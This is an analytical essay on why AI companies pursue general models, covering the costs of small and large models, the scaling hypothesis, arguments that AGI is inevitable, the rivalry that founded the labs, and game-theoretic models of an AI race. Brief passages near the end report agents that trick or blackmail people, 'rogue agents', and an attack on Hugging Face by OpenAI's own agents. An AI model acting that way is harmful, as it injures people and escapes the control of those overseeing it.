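Belcak and colleagues, who published their paper through the chipmaker Nvidia, make the fullest case against using large general models for everything. They write about agents, programs in which a language model does a job using tools such as search engines and databases. They call a model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to be useful to one person. In 2025 that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

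Their main observation is that agents use very little of what a large model can do. An agent that books travel may use its model to pull a date out of an email, put it into a fixed format and pass it to an airline's website, thousands of times a day. Developers pay for the model's broad abilities, then write long instructions to stop it from doing anything beyond these narrow tasks.

By their estimate, a small model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Adapting it to a new task takes only a few hours on a graphics chip, so developers can correct its behaviour overnight. A small model is also easier to train to use only one format, which matters because an ordinary program has to read the output and may fail if a bracket is missing. The agent's own records supply the training examples.

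The paper gives several examples of small models that performed surprisingly well. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched models with 30 billion on tests of common sense and programming while running about 15 times as fast. An 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at using tools. These results show that a small model can be enough for a particular job. They are weaker evidence about the best choice today, because some compare a new small model with an older large one, and buyers can choose a newer large model instead.

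Belcak and colleagues consider the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) can close the gap, and that agents usually break a complicated job into simple steps. This is reasonable, but something has to break the job into steps, and that is often the hard part. They accept that some agents will need a large model for it. In those cases, they recommend using small models for most of the work and a large one sparingly.

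The objection they take most seriously is that specialised models can leave chips idle. A chip costs nearly as much to own when it is idle as when it is in use. A general model receives requests from all over the world at all hours, so its owner can keep the chips busy, but a model that only reads one firm's invoices may sit idle all night. Suppose a small specialised model is 20 times cheaper to run at full load than a large general one, but its chips are busy 5% of the time and the general model's chips are busy 80% of the time. The general model gets 16 times as much use out of each chip, so the specialised one is only 1.25 times cheaper overall.

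A firm that runs its own models also has to set up the machines and hire people to maintain them. Belcak and colleagues say that scheduling software is improving and set-up costs are falling, but they concede that the answer varies from case to case and that "the jury is still out".

The paper attributes the popularity of large models to the money already invested in central data centres, tests that reward breadth, and a lack of publicity for small models. Lack of publicity seems unlikely to be a major cause, because firms that could cut a large bill by a factor of 10 or more have every reason to find out how. Idle chips and specialist staff probably explain more than the paper suggests. Pressure from cheaper models does seem to be growing. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to them was "existential" and that some open-source models were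 just as good. Open-source models can also be general, so this threatens a lab's prices more than the idea of a general model.

### What the figures leave out

The cost condition assumes that both kinds of model do equally good work, but in practice they make different numbers of mistakes, and even a tiny difference can matter more than the price. Suppose a small specialised model saves one cent per query but makes one extra mistake in every thousand queries, and each mistake costs $50 to fix. The extra mistakes add five cents per query, five times the saving. The same calculation can favour the specialised model if it is more reliable, as it might be at filling in a form. Which kind performs better on hard problems is a separate question.

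People also have to check the work. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price of a benchmark answer excludes retries, checking software and the person who approves the result, and that the full price of a completed job has probably fallen much more slowly. This seems right. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which six leading models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for employees. If an expert spends ten minutes checking each answer, a difference of one cent per query is irrelevant, and the firm should buy the model that needs less checking.

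Adapting a model to a firm also costs money. A firm using a general model has to send its rules and documents with each query and pay for the model to process them every time. Fine-tuning builds some of this information into the model once. But Belcak and colleagues' own procedure for fine-tuning takes a fair amount of work, which a large bank can afford more easily than a dentist can. The firm has to record what its agents do, remove private information, sort the records into tasks, choose a small model for each task and train it, and repeat the process as the work changes.

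Finally, prices can be lower than costs. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies have been making large losses, so investors are subsidising customers. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Anthropic's customers in 2025 paid about $1.8 billion more than it cost to answer their queries, but this was less than half of what the company spent on training. Prices that year therefore covered the general model's *c* but only part of its *F*.

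### Cheap general models and expensive new ones

If one general model is cheaper than hundreds of specialised ones, that is a good reason to use a general model, but a much weaker reason to build a more capable one. In the invented example with equal query costs, a new model that cost $5 billion to train would need 500 tasks to break even, compared with 100 for the $1 billion model. If the $1 billion model already did 300 tasks well enough, replacing it would waste money unless the new one could do a lot of work that the old one couldn't.

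A company that cared only about cost would stay a year or two behind the frontier, where the same standard of work is many times cheaper. Many customers can do this by buying the cheaper models that labs sell. But the labs keep spending more on the next model, which suggests that they mainly want its new abilities or the advantage of having it first. They could reply that last year's abilities only became cheap because someone paid for them when they were expensive, and that distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. That is true, but any one company could leave it to another to build the expensive model.

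## The argument that general AI is coming whatever anyone does

A company can leave the expensive model to a rival only if some rival will build it, and many people in the industry assume that one will. In 2021 Altman called technological progress "unstoppable", according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict the future of AI.

People who call AGI inevitable may mean either of two things. Technical inevitability is the claim that generality emerges from scaling whether or not anyone aims at it. If so, a company that only wanted a better translation program could end up with a general system by making its model large enough. Social inevitability is the claim that incentives ensure somebody will build AGI whatever any one actor decides.

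Experiments on models can test the technical claim, but evidence for the social claim has to come from the history of technology and from how companies and governments behave. The two claims also call for different responses. If generality comes from scaling, a promise to build only specialised systems would do little to prevent general AI unless it also limited the scale of training. If incentives are the cause, a law or a treaty could change them, though that would be hard.

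Either claim could be true without the other. Scaling might produce generality, but governments might ban very large training runs. Or scaling might stop working, and companies might try other methods until one succeeded. The technical claim describes only what happens if someone keeps scaling, which costs billions of dollars. Anyone who says AGI is coming whatever people do therefore needs the social claim as well.

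### Why predicting text might produce general ability

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded facts about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, so building in human knowledge helps for about as long as a typical research project lasts, and then a method that can use more computing power overtakes it.

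This history supports general methods, but the systems in it were specialised. The chess program could not play Go. A company could accept all of Sutton's examples and still use one general method to train a hundred separate models, much as DeepMind trained a separate model for each Atari game.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Gwern took this as support for the scaling hypothesis and tried to explain why it might be true.

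A model soon runs out of easy ways to predict text. Gwern measures its error in bits per character, roughly the average amount of extra information the model needs to get the next character right.

| Error, in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
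| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person who does the same task |

Near the bottom of the table, a lot of learning produces only a small improvement. In one of Gwern's examples, Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that uses pronouns correctly beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model has to learn something about temperature to predict whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze, and it has to infer a scheming dinner guest's goals to predict what the guest will say next. Once a model predicts spelling and grammar well, it can improve only by learning things like these.

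Training on enough text also favours understanding over memorisation. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and at some point a procedure for addition takes up less of the model than a list of answers. People write about almost everything they do with their minds, so training a model on the single task of predicting their writing favours learning many skills at once.

Gwern admits that this argument had always felt like a magic trick. A perfect predictor would have to understand everything, but a real model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. *larger language models may disappoint you* similarly objects that an argument about perfect prediction doesn't show that the next affordable increase in size will make a model much more intelligent. Gwern was persuaded mainly because GPT-3 worked. Two years later, in *Scaling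 Hypothesis Revisited*, he reported that the trend had continued. The progress Amodei described in 2026, in subjects as different as law and physics, is further evidence for the trend.

### Smooth errors and sudden abilities

GPT-3's error closely followed a formula:

*error = 2.57 × C*<sup>−0.048</sup>

*C* is the computing power used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion calculations a second for one day). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives an error of 1.73 on the scale its developers used. A thousand times as much computing power would reduce the error by 28%, to 1.24. But Gwern knew of nobody who could say which new abilities that reduction would bring.

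If abilities appear without warning, a company could build a general system by accident. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects apparent examples of such abilities. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

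Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the choice of metric. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the improvement became smooth.

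Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>. As *p* rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. Someone who counts only fully correct answers will think the ability appeared suddenly, but they could have predicted it by tracking the share of correct digits.

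This makes a company less likely to build a general system by accident, as long as it measures the right things. The jumps still matter to users, because a bank can't use a balance with nine correct digits out of ten. But the dispute doesn't settle whether scaling leads to generality, because a model could acquire a broad range of abilities, suddenly or gradually, without becoming general.

### Buying skills one at a time

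Besides training models to predict text, AI companies now buy or build large numbers of reinforcement learning tasks, each with a program that checks whether the model has succeeded. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI. In one typical task, the model summarises revenue by region in an imitation of Excel. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and a good imitation of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, but the number of office tasks is growing quickly. One founder says labs concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on such tasks and imitations within a year.

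Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes the labs' practice of training models to use particular programs as evidence that AGI is not close. People don't need a training phase for every program they might ever use. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, the labs are wasting money by teaching them Excel in advance, and if models won't, they lack an essential part of general intelligence. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to building expert systems. Experts supplied rules for those systems, and now they supply questions and worked examples for models. The practice also resembles the approach Sutton warned against, since Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can".

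The dilemma is a little too simple, because teaching a common skill once may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for using a web browser, but argues that most jobs depend on knowledge from one particular workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him about having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel responds that it would not be worth training a model separately for every small task in every laboratory.

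The labs are betting that they won't have to, because what models learn on some tasks will transfer to others. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also by Patel, describes their reasoning. After millions of tasks in thousands of settings, a model should be able to make progress on an unfamiliar problem despite mistakes and ambiguity. The tasks would then serve the same purpose as the varied text that GPT-3 learned from, and no single task would matter much. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei says models already generalise plenty. The commentary mostly agrees, but adds that models do less well on tasks unlike the ones they trained on.

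Huan and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether training in mathematics improves a model's other abilities in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They compared more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning, using tests of mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had improved little in other areas. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained two versions on mathematics alone, one by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the one trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

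This supports the labs' bet, since they rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the model was small by frontier labs' standards, and a coding test is much closer to mathematics than running a business is. One of the founders Barber and Denain interviewed said mathematics tasks do not transfer as well as others.

Patel mentions a case where transfer seems to have been weak. Models had been improving much more slowly at using websites and ordinary software than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether a model has ordered the right item. He thinks this is mainly because a model needs thousands of attempts at the same task. A lab can make a thousand copies of a coding problem, but Amazon will block a thousand bots that try to check out. If coding skill transferred well enough, the model would need far fewer attempts on websites and software. He also mentions other possible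 causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data, so this is only moderate evidence against transfer.

The evidence from later in 2026 is also mixed. Amodei's report that AI is speeding up AI research counts against Patel, who had found it implausible that models without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build AGI. But none of the models in Epoch AI's November test met Epoch's standard for employees, which is roughly what Patel would expect. The technical claim therefore looks weaker than it did in 2020. Training still produces some abilities that nobody paid for individually, but companies choose the training tasks, partly because they want a general system.

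### From tools to agents

Even a company that only wants to build tools may end up building more autonomous AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern defines a tool as an AI that gives information and leaves the action to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. An agent acts by itself, as a self-driving car does.

Gwern's first argument is economic. People want work done for them, and a tool only tells them how to do it. People are also slow. If a human supervisor takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the process. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the supervisor. In chess tournaments where people and computers played as teams, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern says, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes.

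The second argument is that agents learn better. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, but an agent can choose what to study, run an experiment or spend longer on a hard question. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by answering and taking no other action, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. In practice, an agent has to learn when not to act, and a mistake may do serious harm. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

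The argument explains a trend towards autonomy better than a trend towards generality, because an autonomous agent can still be specialised. A trading program that acts without supervision may be unable to do anything else. Autonomy and generality are connected when the work is varied, because an agent that takes over a whole job has to deal with whatever comes up, including the unusual cases a person used to handle.

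### Mechanize's argument

Gwern describes a pressure that people might resist. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, thinks they can't. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will still reach the valley floor. Their argument has four premises:

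1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies arrive in roughly a fixed order.
2. Separate societies converge on the same technologies, because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
3. Societies can restrain a technology if it has a close substitute, but not if it offers a large and immediate advantage that nothing else can match.
4. Full automation offers such an advantage and has no close substitute.

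They conclude that somebody will build AI that can replace human workers entirely, and that the only real choice is whether to hurry it along or wait for others to build it. They support the first premise with cases of simultaneous invention. For the second, they point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, street grids and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart. For the third, they contrast nuclear weapons with nuclear power. For the fourth, they compare a person with a vacuum cleaner, who can clean only one room at a time, with a company that could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms.

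In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies to each step of this argument. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users, so both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest. He accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, but people can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows. If two independent lines of research each have three steps that must happen in order, the six inventions can arrive in 20 different orders. The first premise therefore rules out some sequences but allows many others, including some in which defences come before the weapons they protect against.

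Convergence also has exceptions. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that civilisations invented independently. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Supporters of the second premise could reply that every society adopts the wheel eventually, but a prediction with no time limit is very hard to refute.

Drago makes a similar complaint about the third premise. The essay first says that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and later limits this to technologies with overwhelming advantages. On that version, any technology that people successfully restrain can't have had an overwhelming advantage, so no case could count against the theory. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it needs a way to identify these technologies before anyone knows whether they were restrained. Barnett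 and colleagues do name full automation in advance, but they give no date for it, so it is unclear when they would have to admit they were wrong.

People can also develop a substitute for a technology. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported it for years. He hopes people will give the same support to AI that helps workers without replacing them. This may fail, because companies can save a lot by removing the worker, as in the cleaning example, and Drago concedes that such tools may not stay competitive at every task. But if he is right about energy, whether the fourth premise is true depends partly on what people decide to build.

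Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that anyone will build AGI as a single system. A cleaning robot, an automated accountant and AlphaFold could each replace human work without being parts of one general model. Barnett and colleagues argue that machines will replace workers, but showing that those machines will be general requires a further argument about cost or transfer.

### From a forecast to a reason

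Even if the forecast is correct and somebody will build AGI, that alone gives nobody a reason to help. If one company's work makes no difference to the outcome, that is as good a reason to stay out as to join in. Barnett and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they argue separately that full automation is desirable and would bring medical cures and great wealth. If they are right about that, it is a reason to build AGI whether or not AGI is inevitable.

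Barnett and colleagues end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks this shows they don't believe their own claim, since people who truly believe something is inevitable don't need to recruit for it. This is not quite fair, because they say they can hasten automation, and they need engineers to do that. But if a few engineers can hasten it, others may be able to delay it, and Barnett and colleagues say in the essay that delay may be possible.

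The timing could matter a great deal. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, compares how countries became independent of Britain. Independence was probably coming for all of them, but Canada and Australia achieved it slowly and fairly peacefully, while India's involved hundreds of thousands of deaths and left it with border disputes that continue today. Similarly, AGI might arrive before or after governments have prepared for it, and under the control of a few companies or many. The essay acknowledges that delay also does harm, because people may die while they wait for a treatment or a safer car. A company deciding how fast to go has to weigh this harm against the risks, and the claim that AGI will arrive eventually doesn't help it do that.

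The incentives could change too. A forecast based on how badly countries cooperate today assumes they will not get much better at it. Drago adds that a person who follows an incentive is still responsible for doing so.

Fisher and Severini raise a different objection, that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. Companies and governments that expect AGI also expect a large advantage for whoever builds it first, so they hurry. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Belief can't make an impossible technology work, but it can determine who pays to find out whether a technology is possible. In 2020 Gwern thought that Google had the money, hardware and people to build something like GPT-3 but lacked OpenAI's faith in scaling. Google changed its priorities after the success of ChatGPT, which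 Gwern had failed to predict and thinks nobody could have predicted.

Fisher and Severini conclude that people should be less confident in predictions of AGI. They point out that such predictions depend not only on technical knowledge but also on assumptions about history, such as the assumption that technology will keep improving exponentially. Predictions that progress will level off can also fail. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis estimated that internet use would stabilise at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Admitting this uncertainty would not stop AI companies from competing, but Fisher and Severini think it would give companies and governments more room to choose what to build.

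## The argument that rivals leave no choice

The belief that somebody will build AGI gives a company a reason to try only if it matters who gets there first. Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed, in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. Altman wondered whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn what a successful start-up pays. Musk thought the idea was probably worth a conversation.

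### How rivalry founded the labs

A month later Altman proposed to Musk that they build "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, so the plan from the start was to build general AI before anyone else did. That email is also in the Tech Emails Files, an archive of documents from Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

OpenAI began in December 2015, and its founders were Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, according to a company court filing (OpenAI, 2025). Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to emails in Fortune (2024). On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. The next day, the founders raised each team member's salary by $100,000.

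In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". According to Tom's Hardware, he feared that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". By January 2018 he thought OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google, and he left its board the next month. Meanwhile, OpenAI had concluded that donations could not pay for its mission, and it set up a for-profit arm to attract investors.

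The founders came to fear one another as well as Google. In September 2017, as they negotiated over the for-profit arm, Sutskever wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator too.

In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Musk says they had lost trust in Altman's leadership (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). Musk is not a neutral witness, because in July 2023 he launched xAI, which he described as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (Fortune, 2023), and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission.

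At the trial in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to a quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. He testified that Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours their own species (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers had described Musk as a "frustrated commercial competitor". The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whose account of the founding was right.

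The emails are better evidence than the testimony, because the founders wrote them in private at the time. But Altman's first message was also a pitch to a rich man who shared his fears, so he had a reason to emphasise Google.

In July 2026 Musk told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance. He said that this, and Anthropic's later split from OpenAI, had sped up the race. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the two companies' rivalry.

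### Four reasons to compete

A company that says its rivals leave it no choice may have any of four reasons in mind. Each applies to a company in a different position in the race, and the events that would allow the company to slow down are different for each.

| Reason | Position it requires | What would let the company slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from being first | First, at least for a while | Rivals slow down too |
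| Keeping power from a worse actor | Ahead of that actor | That actor slows down or becomes trustworthy |
| Influence over safety | Near the front | Other companies are already careful |
| Defence against others' AI | Strong enough to stop an attack | Nobody else has AI that dangerous |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI development to a "winner-take-all" contest, in which whoever first reaches a key capability gets a disproportionate share of the rewards. When one company announces a breakthrough, others hurry to respond and often cut their safety tests short. The value of being first depends on how long the lead lasts. The rapid fall in the price of new AI abilities suggests that a commercial lead is usually brief, unless the leader can use its AI to improve the next model faster than rivals can.

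Altman's 2015 email shows a wish to keep power from a worse actor. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries when he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This reasoning depends on judging character, and people seldom judge themselves to be the worse actor. Musk distrusted Hassabis, Sutskever came to distrust Musk's plan, and Musk later distrusted Altman, so each of them could sincerely believe that the world needed one more lab.

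Amodei's own reason for founding Anthropic was to influence AI safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says the company could reduce the risk from the whole industry by starting a "Race to the Top". Other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published, and its detailed analyses of risk would help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices would also attract talented people, which would put pressure on competitors to adopt the same practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

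Amodei disagrees with people who take the phrase to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He also says the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. The strategy is therefore a reason to be a respected lab near the front, but only a weak reason to be first.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects AI that can break into all but the most secure computer systems, agents that trick or blackmail people, and new technologies such as engineered pathogens. He thinks people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

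A defender would not need a general system to find flaws in software, but it might need one against an attacker that can hack, persuade and design a virus. But a model strong enough for defence is also strong enough to attack. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents shows that a company building AI for defence can add to the dangers others must defend against.

Competition explains the pace of AGI development better than its goal, because none of the four reasons explains why anyone chose generality to begin with. If every rival were building specialised systems, a company would keep up by building better specialised systems. OpenAI's founders worried about a general system because DeepMind had already set out to build one, and DeepMind's founders had other reasons for doing so.

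### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could affect safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is then safe with probability *s*, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

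Two other numbers, *e* and *μ*, describe the situation. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team is equally happy whoever succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing, because there is only something to win if the AI is safe. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

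*s = μ / (en)*

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise more teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
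|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The researchers were surprised to find that more information can increase the danger. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead sets its safety at 0.2, because the second team would gain by undercutting anything higher. This leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability can't tell when the race is close, so they don't cut safety further in response.

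More teams usually increase the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fits the usual pattern, since dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

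In the model, founding OpenAI is rational for a founder who thinks Google's success would be as bad as a disaster, but it is bad for nearly everyone else. A single team has nobody to race, so it takes full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. With *μ* and enmity both at 1 and no information, a second team raises the risk to 50%. For someone who would have been content with either winner, this halves the chance of a good outcome. For the founder, the chance rises from zero to 25%, which is an even chance of winning multiplied by an even chance that the AI is safe.

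These numbers are illustrations. In reality, a lone developer might be careless or impatient, or might not know how to make its AI safe. The model also has each team decide only once, while real companies watch each other and adjust.

### Two labs, two levels of danger

A simpler game shows when rivalry leaves a lab no choice. Two labs can each race or hold back. Winning is worth 10, losing 2, and a disaster 0 to both. If both hold back, no disaster occurs and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 6. A lab that races alone is sure to win unless it causes a disaster, which has a 20% chance of happening. It can expect 8, and the lab that holds back can expect 1.6. If both race, the risk of disaster is 40% and each can expect 3.6.

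Now suppose racing is more dangerous, with a 50% risk of disaster if one lab races and 60% if both do. The table gives one lab's expected payoff in each case.

| | 20% and 40% risk: other lab holds | 20% and 40% risk: other lab races | 50% and 60% risk: other lab holds | 50% and 60% risk: other lab races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 6 | 1.6 | 6 | 1 |
| Race | 8 | 3.6 | 5 | 2.4 |

At the lower risks, a lab does better by racing whatever the other lab does, so both race and get 3.6 each. They would have got 6 each if both had held. At the higher risks, a lab does better by making the same choice as the other, so it prefers to hold only if it is more than 58% confident that the other will hold too.

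Each lab acts on the danger it perceives, and labs may disagree about how great that danger is. Suppose one lab believes the lower figures and the other believes the higher ones. The optimistic lab races regardless. The worried lab expects this and races too, because racing would then give it 2.4 rather than 1. So one optimistic lab is enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid.

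The other payoffs matter too. If the labs trusted each other's values, so that losing was worth 9 instead of 2, holding would be the better choice at the lower risks whatever the other lab did. The argument therefore depends heavily on the belief that rivals are much worse. The game also makes a disaster only slightly worse than losing, which is strange if the disaster is human extinction. If a disaster scored −100, racing alone would be worthwhile only when the risk was below about 3.6%.

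Real companies can change course, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance their AI while safety research moves ahead at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. At intermediate levels they may either race or pace, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. At high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. The two-lab game behaves the same way. If racing together carried a 90% risk and racing alone 50%, a lab would get 0.6 by joining a race and 1 by staying out, so it would hold whatever the other did.

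Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, so restraint in their model doesn't depend on goodwill. Patience and faster safety research both make restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, probably because the teams in their model choose once and can't react, so knowing that a race is close only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that can react also use information to check that a rival is still holding back. Today's labs are closer to this second case because they release models every few months, so transparency is more likely to help them than to hurt.

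### The national version

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the argument to countries. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Whether China is racing is a separate question. If nothing else matters, losing is about as bad as a disaster. Setting the value of losing to 0 changes the result of the two-lab game, because holding is then never better than racing, even at the higher risks of 50% and 60%.

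*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. A race between countries would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the countries to cooperate on safety research.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the argument for a national race defeats itself. The argument assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give a country a decisive military advantage, and that countries act rationally to survive. But a country that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a strong reason to attack first. A race would also raise the risks of losing control of the AI and of undermining democracy at home. They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, as the two labs do at the higher risks, rather than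 a prisoner's dilemma, as the labs do at the lower ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries with unequal chances of winning, also finds that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Both conclusions depend on governments believing that the danger is high, and Bessent's remark does not suggest that he believes this.

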